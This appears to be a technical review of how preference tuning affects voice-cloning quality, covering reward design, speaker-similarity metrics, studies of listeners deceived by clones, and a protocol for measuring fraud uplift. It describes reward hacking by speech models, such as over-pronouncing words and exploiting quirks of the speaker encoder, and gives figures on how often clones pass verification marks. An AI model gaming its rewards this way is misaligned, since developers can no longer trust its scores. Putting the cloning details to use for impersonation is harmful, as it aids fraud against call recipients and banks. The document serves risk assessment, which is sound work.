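| B | 0 | 0.66 | 1.000 | 0.776 | 0.933 | +0.65 |
| C | 1 | 0.74 | 0.975 | 0.871 | 0.944 | +1.12 |
| D | 2 | 0.62 | 0.950 | 0.729 | 0.884 | −1.50 |

The mean score is 0.918 and the standard deviation is 0.023. Training reinforces C most strongly because its voice is closest to the clip, even though it has a wrong word. Training discourages A, which has every word right but the least similar voice.

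This result is surprising given the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It arises because WER is divided by 2 and SIM by only 0.85. The score is therefore 0.7 − 0.35 × WER + 0.353 × SIM, so a gain of 0.01 in SIM offsets a rise of one percentage point in WER. When the recogniser finds no errors in any of the candidates, which must be common for easy sentences, similarity alone determines which candidates training reinforces.

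A formula with equal weights can put less pressure on likeness. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) from Inworld, a company that sells speech models, describes a score that adds e^(−2.5 × WER), (SIM + 1)/2 and a rescaled prediction of sound quality. Near zero errors, one percentage point of WER lowers this score as much as a 0.05 drop in SIM, which is five times the equivalent drop in the Audio8 formula. If the four candidates had equal sound quality, B would come first, A second, and C only just above the average. An assessor who compared only the published weights would misjudge which of the two recipes puts more pressure on likeness.

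The choice of divisor also matters. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation turned differences of a few hundredths into advantages above 1. Inworld's developers skip the division because it can give some prompts too much influence. In *M5-TTS*, a report on a very small cloning model, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute a separate advantage for each reward before applying weights of 1.0 for similarity and 0.5 for well-placed pauses. All the advantages then have the same spread, so the weights directly set each reward's relative influence. But if the candidates' SIM values ran only from 0.700 to 0.703, this method would treat that trivial difference as if it were a large one. In their second stage, Cai and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

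The advantage calculation doesn't compare the tuned model with the base checkpoint, so developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original. Inworld, the AuK team, and Li and colleagues all include this penalty. NVIDIA's default GRPO settings omit it, so little besides a small learning rate keeps the model near its starting point.

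### Who or what does the preferring

Preference tuning rarely relies on people's judgments of speaker similarity, although the term suggests that people listened and chose. In the recipes below, whenever similarity counts towards the score, a speaker encoder measures it.

| Model | Method | Judge of likeness | Other rewards | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | DPO | Speaker encoder | WER, steady loudness, predicted naturalness, ratings by language models | None described |
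| Magpie-TTS (default) | GRPO | Speaker encoder | Character errors, estimated sound quality | None |
| TTS-1 | GRPO | Speaker encoder | WER, predicted sound quality | None |
| M5-TTS | GRPO | Speaker encoder | Pauses, character errors | None |
| AuK | GRPO for cloning | Speaker encoder | Correct wording | For editing only |
| Audio8-TTS, second stage | GRPO | Speaker encoder | WER, realism critic | A listening study used to train the critic |
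| Korean call-centre voice | DPO | None | None | 200 pairs per round |

The *AuK Technical Report* gives a reason for this division of labour. The developers had people rate 9,080 edited recordings as failed, partly successful or successful, because whether an edit sounds right is subjective. They considered automatic metrics reliable for cloning. Relying on metrics is reasonable for checking that the wording is correct but more doubtful for judging likeness, because Chen and colleagues found that an accurate speaker encoder doesn't necessarily match listeners' judgements of which voices sound alike.

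Human raters mostly judge naturalness. Shin and colleagues collected 200 pairs per round for a call-centre voice, aiming for natural prosody. The model had only one voice, so speaker similarity was not at issue. They then had 27 people compare several systems and converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. The base model scored 1,150 and the three DPO rounds scored 1,097, 1,190 and 1,064. Only the second round beat the base, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The study supports the claim that a few hundred human choices can tune a model without flattening its speech, but gives only slight evidence that they improved it.

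GRPO scores every candidate at every step, so a larger system needs far more judgments than people can supply during training. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a critic, a small network that stands in for listeners. They first ran a blind listening study in which six speech systems read the same sentences in the same cloned voices, and used the results to rank the systems, with real human recordings placed at the top. They trained the critic to reproduce that order on four of the systems and to give lower scores as they shortened the pauses in a recording. The critic also ranked the other two systems correctly, so it had learned more than how to recognise particular systems.

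In a further blind test, listeners rated the model tuned on WER and SIM alone about the same as the model before any GRPO, and rated the model tuned with the critic substantially higher. Most of the rise in SIM also came in the critic stage. Because the first stage, tuning on WER and SIM alone, improved both scores, an assessor who saw only those results might expect an improvement that listeners didn't hear.

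Li and colleagues trained a network of the same kind, VoiceJudge, on about 100,000 human preference pairs, but used it only for evaluation. It rated their model as more natural than a competing model in about 85% of comparisons. Its choice changed in 7.4% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two recordings. This inconsistency would add noise if VoiceJudge were used as a reward.

None of these developers asked trained listeners, such as phoneticians who compare voices for courts, to judge likeness, although such listeners would be the obvious choice. Vu and colleagues use "expert" to mean a source of good speech, either real recordings or the output of the stronger model Qwen3-TTS. Using expert speech as the preferred output, which seems a natural way to teach likeness, gave inconsistent results. With DPO, CosyVoice's WER on one test set rose from 3.9% to 4.6% when the experts were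 real recordings, but fell to 3.3% when they were Qwen3-TTS speech. SIM dropped slightly in both cases. This is partly because the student model must first convert the expert speech into its own tokens, and the real recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility in the conversion.

### How rewards go wrong

A model can raise its score in ways its developer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for low WER can easily lower it by speaking slowly and over-pronouncing every word, which sounds less natural but leads recognisers to make fewer mistakes. Signs of this are longer recordings and lower listener ratings as WER improves.

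Tuning can flatten intonation too. Shin and colleagues also tuned their Korean model with GRPO, using a reward that combined character errors with a measure of how probable the output was. Character errors fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, the lowest of any system they tested. However, the range of pitch narrowed, and the model's Elo rating fell from 1,150 to 754, which would mean losing about nine in ten comparisons with its base model. The reward did not depend on intonation, so it did not penalize flatter speech. A plot of pitch before and after tuning shows the narrower range, which few readers would suspect from the error rate alone.

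They next added speaker similarity to the reward, with a weight of 0.2. Similarity rose, but the character error rate reached 42.6%, largely because the model often failed to stop after finishing the text. Listeners still preferred this version to the monotone one. Similarity rewards don't always increase errors. Inworld used them and saw errors fall, as did Li and colleagues. But this result shows that a model can have a higher SIM and still be useless for any purpose, including fraud.

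In the worked example, candidate C's high similarity made up for a wrong word. AuK's scoring is designed to prevent this. It compares all candidates on wording, but compares only those with no wording errors on similarity. (For Chinese, it ignores confusions between words that sound the same, since the speech itself is correct.) Under this rule, C and D would get no credit for their voices. If the two comparisons were simply added together, using the Audio8 formula for intelligibility, B would have an advantage of about +1.9, A −0.1, C −0.3 and D −1.5. Training would then reinforce B, which combines correct words with a good likeness.

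Li and colleagues keep the similarity reward for the whole recording and penalise errors where they occur. They match the recogniser's transcript to the text character by character, and lower the advantage of the frames around each mistake. Some of the penalty also reaches earlier characters in the same clause, because the choice that caused an error may precede it. With this method, C would keep its similarity reward everywhere except around the wrong word. Both remedies produce cleaner clones, which an impersonator would also want, without weakening the pressure to match the target's voice. To avoid that pressure, a developer would have to leave similarity out of the reward.

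Using human judgments doesn't remove the problem, because a model can exploit a critic too. Cai and colleagues had trained their critic to give shortened pauses lower scores, so a model could raise its score by making longer recordings. To prevent this, they penalized any candidate more than 35% longer than a human recording of the same sentence. Average length then stayed within 6% of its starting value, which suggests the higher ratings did not come from added length.

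The hardest case to detect is a similarity score that rises without the voice becoming more like the person's. Tuning may raise SIM by amplifying other features, such as the sound of the room. Testing with the encoder that supplied the reward can't reveal this. Inworld used a version of WavLM fine-tuned for speaker verification both to reward TTS-1 and to measure its similarity afterwards. A rise that also appeared with an unrelated encoder would be better evidence of a closer likeness. If the score rose only with the encoder used for the reward, that would suggest the model had learned to exploit that encoder's quirks.

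## Measuring how much the tuning adds to cloning

Several developers have scored the same model just before and after preference tuning. Where they rewarded speaker similarity, SIM usually rose, by up to 0.04. It fell by 0.13 in a model tuned for expressive delivery. These are the best public figures on how much more a clone sounds like the person copied after tuning, but the choice of starting point, settings and speaker encoder can affect them as much as the tuning does.

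### Scores before and after tuning

*Seed-TTS* (2024), a report from ByteDance, describes using REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO, to reward a model for similarity and intelligibility. SIM in English rose from 0.762 to 0.766. In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used DPO and got a larger rise, from 0.635 to 0.667.

Later results varied in both directions. *F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a model that generates speech entirely by flow matching. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes GRPO with four rewards. *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on a Tencent model. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS to match its delivery to the text, so that a flat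 reference clip would no longer produce flat speech. The table gives scores on the Seed-TTS benchmark, with error rates by word for English and by character for Chinese.

| Model | Rewarded or preferred | Language | SIM before | SIM after | Change | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS (2024) | Similarity, intelligibility | English | 0.762 | 0.766 | +0.004 | 2.25% | 1.95% |
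| | | Chinese | 0.796 | 0.801 | +0.005 | 1.12% | 1.00% |
| F5R-TTS (2025) | Similarity, intelligibility | Chinese | 0.689 | 0.730 | +0.041 | 2.01% | 1.48% |
| GLM-TTS (2025) | Similarity, intelligibility, emotion, laughter | English | 0.672 | 0.681 | +0.009 | 2.23% | 1.91% |
| | | Chinese | 0.761 | 0.764 | +0.003 | 1.03% | 0.89% |
| Voxtral (2026) | Similarity, intelligibility, loudness, naturalness | English | 0.62–0.64 | 0.628 | within 0.01 | 1.58% | 1.23% |
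| Tenlai-TTS 2.0 (2026) | Similarity, intelligibility, speaking rate, completeness | English | 0.744 | 0.766 | +0.022 | 1.27% | 1.08% |
| | | Chinese | 0.782 | 0.811 | +0.029 | 0.74% | 0.77% |
| Expressive Qwen3-TTS (2026) | Expressive delivery first; similarity added later | English | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.13 | 1.23% | 1.55% |
| | | Chinese | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.97% | 0.88% |

The smallest changes may be noise. The benchmark has about 1,000 English items and 2,000 Chinese ones. If we assume, plausibly, that scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two independent averages has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.009 in English and ±0.006 in Chinese. The rises for Seed-TTS in both languages and for GLM-TTS in Chinese fall inside those margins. The true margins are narrower because both checkpoints read the same texts in the same voices. Seed-TTS also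 gained 0.006 on a set of difficult sentences, so its improvement is probably real, though very small.

The "before" column depends on which checkpoint counts as the base. Sun and colleagues altered the open model F5-TTS to output probabilities, which GRPO needs. The altered model, which had a SIM of 0.689, is the base checkpoint. Their abstract compares the tuned model with the unaltered F5-TTS, which had a SIM of 0.698, and reports a 4.6% rise in SIM and a 29.5% fall in WER. Measured from the base checkpoint, SIM rose 6.0% and WER fell 26.4%. The published comparison therefore slightly understates GRPO's effect on likeness and overstates its effect on intelligibility.

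The choice of base matters far more for the expressive model, which was tuned in three stages. DPO lowered its English SIM from 0.72 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning with similarity among the rewards raised it to 0.62, and a final stage that trained the model on its own output for more expressive clips lowered it to 0.59. A developer who treated the DPO checkpoint as the base could truthfully report that reinforcement learning raised SIM by 0.07, even though the resulting model was still 0.10 below the original Qwen3-TTS.

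### Why the changes differ

A weaker starting point leaves more room for improvement, but only some of the results fit this explanation. When Sun and colleagues repeated their experiment with different pretraining recordings, the base checkpoint's SIM was 0.726 instead of 0.689, and GRPO added 0.028 instead of 0.041. Seed-TTS started higher still and gained almost nothing. But Tenlai-TTS gained 0.029 in Chinese from a start of 0.782, while GLM-TTS gained only 0.003 from a start of 0.761.

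The contrast between GLM-TTS and Tenlai-TTS may come from which part of the model the developers tuned. In GLM-TTS, they tuned a language model that picks one of about 32,000 tokens 25 times a second. Those tokens carry at most about 0.4 kilobits per second, and a separate network adds much of the sound of the voice afterwards. The tuned part of Tenlai-TTS produces lists of continuous numbers carrying up to 11.1 kilobits per second, about 30 times as much, so training could affect far more of what makes a voice recognisable. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's researchers tuned Voxtral's acoustic network as well as its language model and SIM hardly changed.

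Voxtral's developers may have trained very gently, since *Voxtral TTS* reports a learning rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁸. Similarity to the speaker was also only one of several criteria for choosing the pairs. A recording preferred because it had no missing words might have sounded no more like the speaker than the rejected one, and such a pair teaches the model nothing about likeness.

In the *GLM-TTS Technical Report*, the effect of tuning on SIM depended on the training settings. The developers kept the reward design the same and varied how much each update could change the model and how random its samples were. On their own test of emotional speech, SIM was 0.761 before tuning and between 0.755 and 0.781 afterward. The loosest setting gave the highest SIM and the most emotional speech, but slightly more character errors than before tuning. The developers warn that loose limits also make reward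 hacking more likely.

Some rewards reduce similarity. When the same developers rewarded audible laughter, SIM on another emotional test fell from 0.763 to about 0.747 at each of the three reward weights they tried. They attribute this to a person's laugh having a different timbre from their ordinary speech. A genuine recording of the person laughing would presumably also score lower against a calm clip, so part of such a drop would come from how SIM measures similarity rather than from a worse clone.

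Hu and colleagues concluded that this explanation could not fully account for their much larger fall, because listeners' similarity ratings dropped too. Their training data suggest another cause. The preferred recordings came from a Google speech model, and voice conversion software then changed many of them into the target speakers' voices. The rejected recordings were Qwen3-TTS's own clones. If the converted voices were poorer likenesses than the clones, DPO would have trained the model to produce livelier speech in a less accurate voice. The later reinforcement learning stage had a similar trade-off. Without its reward for expressive prosody, English SIM was 0.66 instead of 0.62, but a score for emotional delivery fell from 92.3 to 62.9.

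Over the whole process, the model's average score for emotional delivery rose from 18.5 to 81.2. An assessor who relied on SIM would have concluded that this tuning reduced the risk, even though the better emotional delivery could outweigh the poorer likeness in a fake distress call.

### One attempt or the best of several

An average also does not show how much a model's recordings vary. Tian and colleagues compared scores over ten samples, and the result is more useful to an assessor than the average score.

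| SIM | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of ten | 0.520 | 0.592 | +0.072 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.667 | +0.032 |
| Best of ten | 0.722 | 0.732 | +0.010 |

Tuning raised the worst score seven times as much as the best one, and the model produced many fewer poor likenesses. A fraudster on a live call, who has to use the first take, benefits from both the higher average and the rarer failures. Someone preparing a voicemail can choose the best of several takes, so they gain only about 0.010.

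The fair baseline for prepared recordings is therefore the best of several outputs from the base checkpoint. In this experiment the base model's best of ten, at 0.722, was well above the tuned model's average of 0.667. A rough calculation suggests that two attempts would have been enough to match it. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of ten lie on average 3.08 standard deviations apart. The base model's gap of 0.202 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.066. The better of two attempts lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean:

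0.635 + 0.56 × 0.066 = 0.672

On this estimate, keeping the better of two base recordings gives about the same similarity as a single recording from the tuned model.

Tuning can still matter when an impersonator has several attempts, because a verification system applies a pass mark, and small differences between good recordings can decide whether they pass. The same bell-curve assumption gives the tuned model a standard deviation of 0.045. The next table uses these estimates to calculate how many recordings would pass at two illustrative marks.

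| Pass mark | Attempts | Base | Tuned | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | One | 70% | 93% | 23 points |
| 0.60 | Best of ten | over 99% | over 99% | none |
| 0.70 | One | 16% | 23% | 7 points |
| 0.70 | Best of ten | 83% | 93% | 10 points |

Repeated attempts remove the uplift completely at the lenient mark but increase it slightly at the strict mark, because the base model passes the strict mark so rarely that ten attempts still fail fairly often. The bell curve also overestimates the base model's best score, predicting 0.736 where Tian and colleagues found 0.722, so the real uplift at the strict mark could be larger than ten points. Tuning adds little to prepared recordings only where the base model already passes reasonably often.

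These calculations assume that the impersonator can tell which take is best. A speaker encoder can rank recordings by SIM, but the top-ranked one may not be the one a relative would find most convincing. The recording with the highest of ten scores also tends to be one that the encoder scored too high by chance. An assessor can avoid counting that error as likeness by choosing the take with one encoder and scoring it with another.

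Intelligibility affects reliability too, because a missing word can spoil a recording however good the voice is. Tuning changed Voxtral's intelligibility more than its voice similarity. On a multilingual test, WER fell from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French, and the developers noticed fewer skipped words and fewer recordings that faded in volume. If word errors were independent, the chance of an error-free 20-word message would rise from 43% to 85% in German (0.9592²⁰ and 0.9917²⁰). In practice errors cluster in a few bad recordings, so both chances are probably higher and the difference smaller. In Hindi, WER rose from 3.39% to 4.99% after tuning. So although Voxtral's SIM barely changed, tuning may have made a single attempt more likely to succeed in some languages and less likely in others.

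Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit with noisy reference clips, which may resemble the recordings a stranger can find online. Across 140 test recordings, tuning raised SIM from 0.684 to 0.726, about as much as with the full set of clips. It also lowered WER from 2.35% to 1.54%. The tuned model made fewer errors with noisy clips than the base model did on the general test.

### Changes that matter more than tuning

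Developers change many things between successive models, and some of these changes raise similarity more than preference tuning does. The following table compares the effects of both within the same model family.

| Model | Other change | Language | SIM before | SIM after | Change | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenlai-TTS 2.0 | More noise in the speech representation | English | 0.697 | 0.745 | +0.048 | +0.022 |
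| Seed-TTS | Generating all speech by diffusion | English | 0.762 | 0.790 | +0.028 | +0.004 |
| GLM-TTS | New speech tokeniser | Chinese | 0.752 | 0.761 | +0.009 | +0.003 |
| F5R-TTS | Different pretraining recordings | Chinese | 0.689 | 0.726 | +0.037 | +0.041 |

The change in Tenlai-TTS looks backwards at first. The model represents speech as 25 frames a second, each a list of 384 numbers, and its developers add random noise to the numbers during training. The noise limits how much information a frame can carry:

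bits per frame = (384/2) × log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, relative to a signal of strength 1. At σ = 0.2 the limit is about 903 bits per frame, or 22.6 kilobits per second. At σ = 0.5 it is 446 bits, or 11.1 kilobits per second. Gao and colleagues found that the cleaner representation rebuilt existing recordings better, with a similarity of 0.923 against 0.897 in English. But it was worse for cloning, because the language model had to predict details it couldn't predict well. Halving the information made prediction easier and the clones more similar.

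Vocabulary size had an even larger effect when Xiang and colleagues tested versions of the Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS tokeniser. Increasing the vocabulary from 6,561 to 19,683 tokens raised English similarity from 0.62 to 0.78, and tripling it again made almost no further difference. The rise is about four times the largest gain from tuning in the table, but the two aren't directly comparable because the similarity scores come from different speaker encoders.

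Settings that anyone can change when generating speech also affect accuracy and similarity. In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) tuned a multilingual model on outputs ranked by speech recognition and speaker verification, and found that a guidance setting, which strengthens the influence of the text and the reference clip, further increased the tuned model's accuracy and similarity. In Tenlai-TTS, raising the equivalent setting from 0 to 2 cut WER from 11.6% to 5.5%, while SIM stayed between 0.752 and 0.764. Withholding the reference clip from the language model, while still giving it to the parts that produce the sound, cut WER from 6.0% to 3.6% and slightly raised SIM.

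An assessor who studies only the preference tuning could therefore find it harmless and approve a model that impersonates voices far better than its predecessor because of a new tokeniser. Tuning still deserves separate attention because it takes little compute. Sun and colleagues pretrained their model for a million updates, and their GRPO stage took 1,100 more with much smaller batches. If a model's weights are open, an outsider could add a similar stage after release, so withholding the tuned version would reduce the risk by less than the before-and-after scores suggest.

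### Where SIM stops being informative

All of these gains are in SIM, and for good clones a higher SIM may no longer mean a closer likeness. Seed-TTS's English clones score higher than other genuine recordings of the same people (0.762 against 0.730). *Seed-TTS* also reports that passing the genuine recordings through the model's vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, lowered their SIM to 0.702. Every clone passes through the vocoder too, so when both receive the same processing, the clones' lead is 0.060 rather than 0.032.

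Gao and colleagues, who also think that SIM and WER become less able to distinguish between systems as quality improves, measured other ways a clone follows its clip. Across the English test, the loudness of their clones correlated with the loudness of the clips at 0.927, but loudness depends heavily on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. The correlation for speaking rate, which is closer to a personal habit, was only 0.401. A model can evidently copy a recording closely and still miss something that a friend of the speaker might notice.

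This affects how much weight to give each result in the first table. Genuine Chinese recordings score 0.750. Tenlai-TTS rose from 0.782 to 0.811, and because both scores are above 0.750, the gain is weak evidence that the clones became more like the people they imitate. F5R-TTS rose from 0.689 to 0.730, which is still below the score for genuine recordings, so its gain is more likely to reflect a better likeness.

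The ranking of cloning systems also depends on which speaker encoder scores them. Xiang and colleagues scored several systems with two encoders, the version of WavLM that most developers use and another verification network, ERes2Net. These are their English results.

| Speech | SIM by WavLM | SIM by ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 0.786 | 0.771 |
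| Dots.TTS | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| F5-TTS | 0.647 | 0.742 |

The models' ranking depends on the encoder. LongCat-AudioDiT ranks first under WavLM and fourth under ERes2Net. VoxCPM2 scores higher than the genuine recordings under WavLM but lower under ERes2Net, while CosyVoice 3 does the opposite. VoxCPM2 leads CosyVoice 3 by 0.033 under WavLM but trails it by 0.064 under ERes2Net. This difference of nearly 0.10 is more than twice the largest gain from tuning in the first table, so a rise of 0.02 under one encoder could disappear or reverse under the one a bank uses.

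The risk is greatest when the test encoder also supplied the reward, as it did for Inworld's TTS-1. Sun and colleagues avoided this by rewarding similarity with one encoder, WeSpeaker, and testing with another, WavLM. Their gain of 0.041 is the most convincing rise in the first table because it was measured with an encoder that the model had not trained against. The same precaution suits other measures. *AlignDPO* (2026), a method for reducing skipped and invented words, uses one speech recognition model to rank the candidates for training and a different one to count errors in the test. Xiang and colleagues, however, used the same predictor, DNSMOS, both to reward sound quality and to report it.

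Using an unrelated encoder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Encoders trained on the same public recordings may share weaknesses, so a model that has learned to exploit a weakness in one could also exploit it in the others. The resulting clones might also get past a verification system with the same weakness, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss a suspicious rise in similarity scores as harmless, even if no listener could hear the difference.

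### A protocol for measuring uplift

The following procedure addresses these problems. A developer can run it with ordinary computing resources before recruiting any listeners.

1. Save the checkpoint immediately before preference tuning and the one immediately after it. If the tuning has several stages, save one after each, so that a recovery in the second stage can't hide a loss in the first. If the tuning also includes ordinary training on new recordings, train a control model on those recordings alone.

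2. Recruit speakers who agree in writing to the cloning and whose voices are not in the training data. Record each of them on two different days, in different rooms and with different microphones. Use the first recording as the reference clip and compare the clones with the second. A clone then gains nothing by copying the room.

3. Cut the clips to several lengths, such as 3, 10 and 30 seconds, and prepare telephone-quality and noisy copies. Choose texts that need calm speech and texts that need strong emotion. Ask the speakers to perform some of the emotional texts themselves, because a calm recording is a poor standard for judging a frightened voice.

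4. Generate speech from every checkpoint with the same clips, texts and settings. Then repeat the test with each checkpoint at whatever guidance setting suits it best. The first comparison isolates the effect of the tuning, and the second is closer to what a user who adjusts the settings could achieve.

5. Make ten recordings for each combination of clip and text. Keep the first as the single attempt. Let one encoder choose the best of the ten, and score that recording with others.

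6. Score with at least two encoders that played no part in the training, the rewards or the selection of preference pairs. For each encoder, also score genuine pairs of recordings from the same speaker and from different speakers. Use these scores to set a pass mark before looking at any clones. For example, the mark could be the score that 90% of genuine same-speaker pairs exceed, provided that very few different-speaker pairs do. Pass rates set in this way are comparable between encoders, which raw SIM scores are not.

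7. Count a recording as a pass only if it is complete, has the right words and exceeds the pass mark. Publish the results for each encoder separately, since an average would conceal a disagreement. Report SIM and WER as well, so that others can see whether a change in the pass rate came from a better likeness or from fewer spoiled sentences.

8. Calculate a margin of error for the uplift. With n independent recordings from each checkpoint and pass rates p₀ and p₁, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n]. For pass rates of 60% and 66%, about 2,000 recordings from each give a margin of three percentage points. Recordings of the same speaker tend to succeed or fail together, so 2,000 recordings of 20 people are worth much less than 2,000 of 500 people. Repeatedly resampling whole speakers from the results, and recalculating the uplift each time, gives a more honest margin.

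9. Break the results down by language, accent, age and sex. Voxtral's overall improvement in WER concealed a decline in Hindi, and an average uplift near zero could likewise conceal a large one for a particular group of speakers.

The main result is four pass rates for each encoder, covering the base and tuned checkpoints on a single attempt and on the best of ten. The single-attempt difference between the checkpoints is the uplift for live calls, and the best-of-ten difference is the uplift for prepared recordings. If both checkpoints pass equally often on the best of ten, withholding the tuned model would do little to stop a patient impersonator who already has the base model.

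## Testing whether listeners are deceived

A listening test can measure whether listeners think a voice sounds human, whether they think it sounds like a particular person, or whether they would do what the speaker asks. Reports of people being "fooled" by clones often don't distinguish between these outcomes. A clone may sound human but nothing like the listener's sister, and a listener may find a voice suspicious and send the caller money anyway. Preference tuning could change any one of these outcomes without changing the others.

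### Does it sound human?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, took recordings of 40 people and cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, using commercial software from the company ElevenLabs. Fifty British listeners judged 62% of the genuine recordings and 58% of the clones to be human. To separate skill from a habit of answering "human", the researchers calculated a measure called d′ (d-prime):

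d′ = z(share of genuine recordings called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. z(0.62) is 0.31 and z(0.58) is 0.20, so d′ is about 0.1. A d′ of 0 would mean that listeners couldn't tell the two apart at all. Another test with 50 listeners gave 72% and 70%.

When Lavan and colleagues mixed 40 genuine recordings with voice clones, listeners called 62% of the genuine recordings human. That rose to 81% when the same recordings were mixed with cruder synthetic voices that did not imitate a specific person. An assessor who tested the base model's clones in one session and the tuned model's in another could therefore mistake a change in the listeners' standards for an effect of tuning.

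Clones were less convincing in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) than in the study by Lavan and colleagues. The 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of genuine recordings, a d′ of about 0.7. Both teams used ElevenLabs, so the difference probably comes from the recordings. Lavan and colleagues used read sentences and edited out breaths, clicks and hesitations. Barrington and colleagues also included unscripted answers, which their listeners judged more accurately than read speech. The six recordings that every listener classified correctly were all genuine, and five were unscripted. A test that uses only clean, read sentences will probably make a model look more deceptive than it would be in conversation.

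*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on the opening lines of scam calls about banking, tax and prizes. They correctly classified only 37.5% of 16 clips as human or synthetic, which is worse than guessing. But the clips came from two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and the humans were reading "uh" and "um" from a script, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability to tell the difference. Because the synthetic voices were stock ones that copied nobody, the experiment is relevant to a fraudster posing as a bank employee but doesn't measure impersonation of a particular person.

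### Does it sound like the person?

Barrington and colleagues also played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, put the same question to 1,290 listeners and collected 124,876 answers about the voices of 100 public figures. They made their clones with a different commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person" when the first clip was genuine.

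| Second clip | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, genuine | 100% | 69% |
| Clone of that person | 83.3% | 59% |
| Different person, genuine | 11.1% | 26% |

Listeners in the Cartesia experiment rejected many genuine pairs, because Tang and Groh took the two clips from different interviews and podcasts, in which a person may sound quite different. When they cut both clips from a single recording, "same" answers rose to 91%. The middle row alone therefore overstates the gap between the Cartesia and ElevenLabs clones. It is fairer to measure how far a clone gets from the score of a different person towards the score of the real one. The ElevenLabs clones get 81% of the way, (83.3 − 11.1)/(100 − 11.1), and the Cartesia clones 77%, (59 − 26)/(69 − 26). The two results are close, although one column contains medians and the other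 averages.

These answers also allow a check on SIM. The best of the eleven speech models that Tang and Groh tested explained 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. Its error rate at speaker verification was 12%, yet it matched listeners' answers as well as encoders with error rates below 2% did, which fits what Chen and colleagues found with natural voices.

High SIM scores also overstated how often listeners would accept clones. Tang and Groh worked out how "same" answers rose with SIM for genuine recordings, and for all eleven models, listeners accepted synthetic pairs with high SIM less often than that relationship predicted. An assessor who used it to convert a gain in SIM into a deception rate would probably overestimate the uplift. Nearly all of the synthetic voices came from one system, however, so the size of the error may differ for voices from other systems.

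### Friends, older people and telephone lines

Most of these listeners didn't know the voices they were judging, whereas victims of family emergency calls know the voice being imitated. Early results in *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, an article from the British security research centre CREST, suggest that this familiarity doesn't protect them. Among 120 participants, accuracy at spotting AI-generated samples was 63% for Donald Trump's voice and about 73% for that of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. With only two voices, the difference could instead mean that Trump's is easier to clone.

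*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews another experiment, in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. However, people who hear a professor in lectures know that voice much less well than parents know the voice of a daughter they hear every day. Both experiments also asked listeners whether the voice was AI-generated rather than who was speaking.

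Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distracted people are easier to fool. Thirty listeners judged whether newsreaders' voices were cloned or genuine, sometimes while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate. But a memory task is much milder than being told that a relative has been kidnapped, so the result is weak evidence that people would stay as accurate during a distress call.

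The evidence on age is limited and mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, while Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy declined with age. Lavan and colleagues recruited nobody over 65, and only six of Tang and Groh's 1,258 questionnaire respondents were 65 or older. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports focus groups in which 37 people aged 65 and over discussed deepfake scams. They often relied on people they trusted, such as a grandchild, to help them detect fraud. This helps if they ring the grandchild back to check a call, but not if they trust the call because it sounds like the grandchild.

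Poor sound may not affect clones and real people equally. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners heard speech through static and identified 67.5% of the words from clones but only 54.1% from the original speakers. On a bad line, a clone might be easier to understand than the real person, or its unusual clarity might make listeners suspicious. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a test with degraded audio.

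### Would the listener act?

A rise in "same person" answers can't be read as an equal rise in successful frauds, because what people believe about a caller's identity doesn't fully determine whether they comply. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied even after expressing suspicion. An employee may also fully believe that the chief executive is calling and still follow the company's payment rules.

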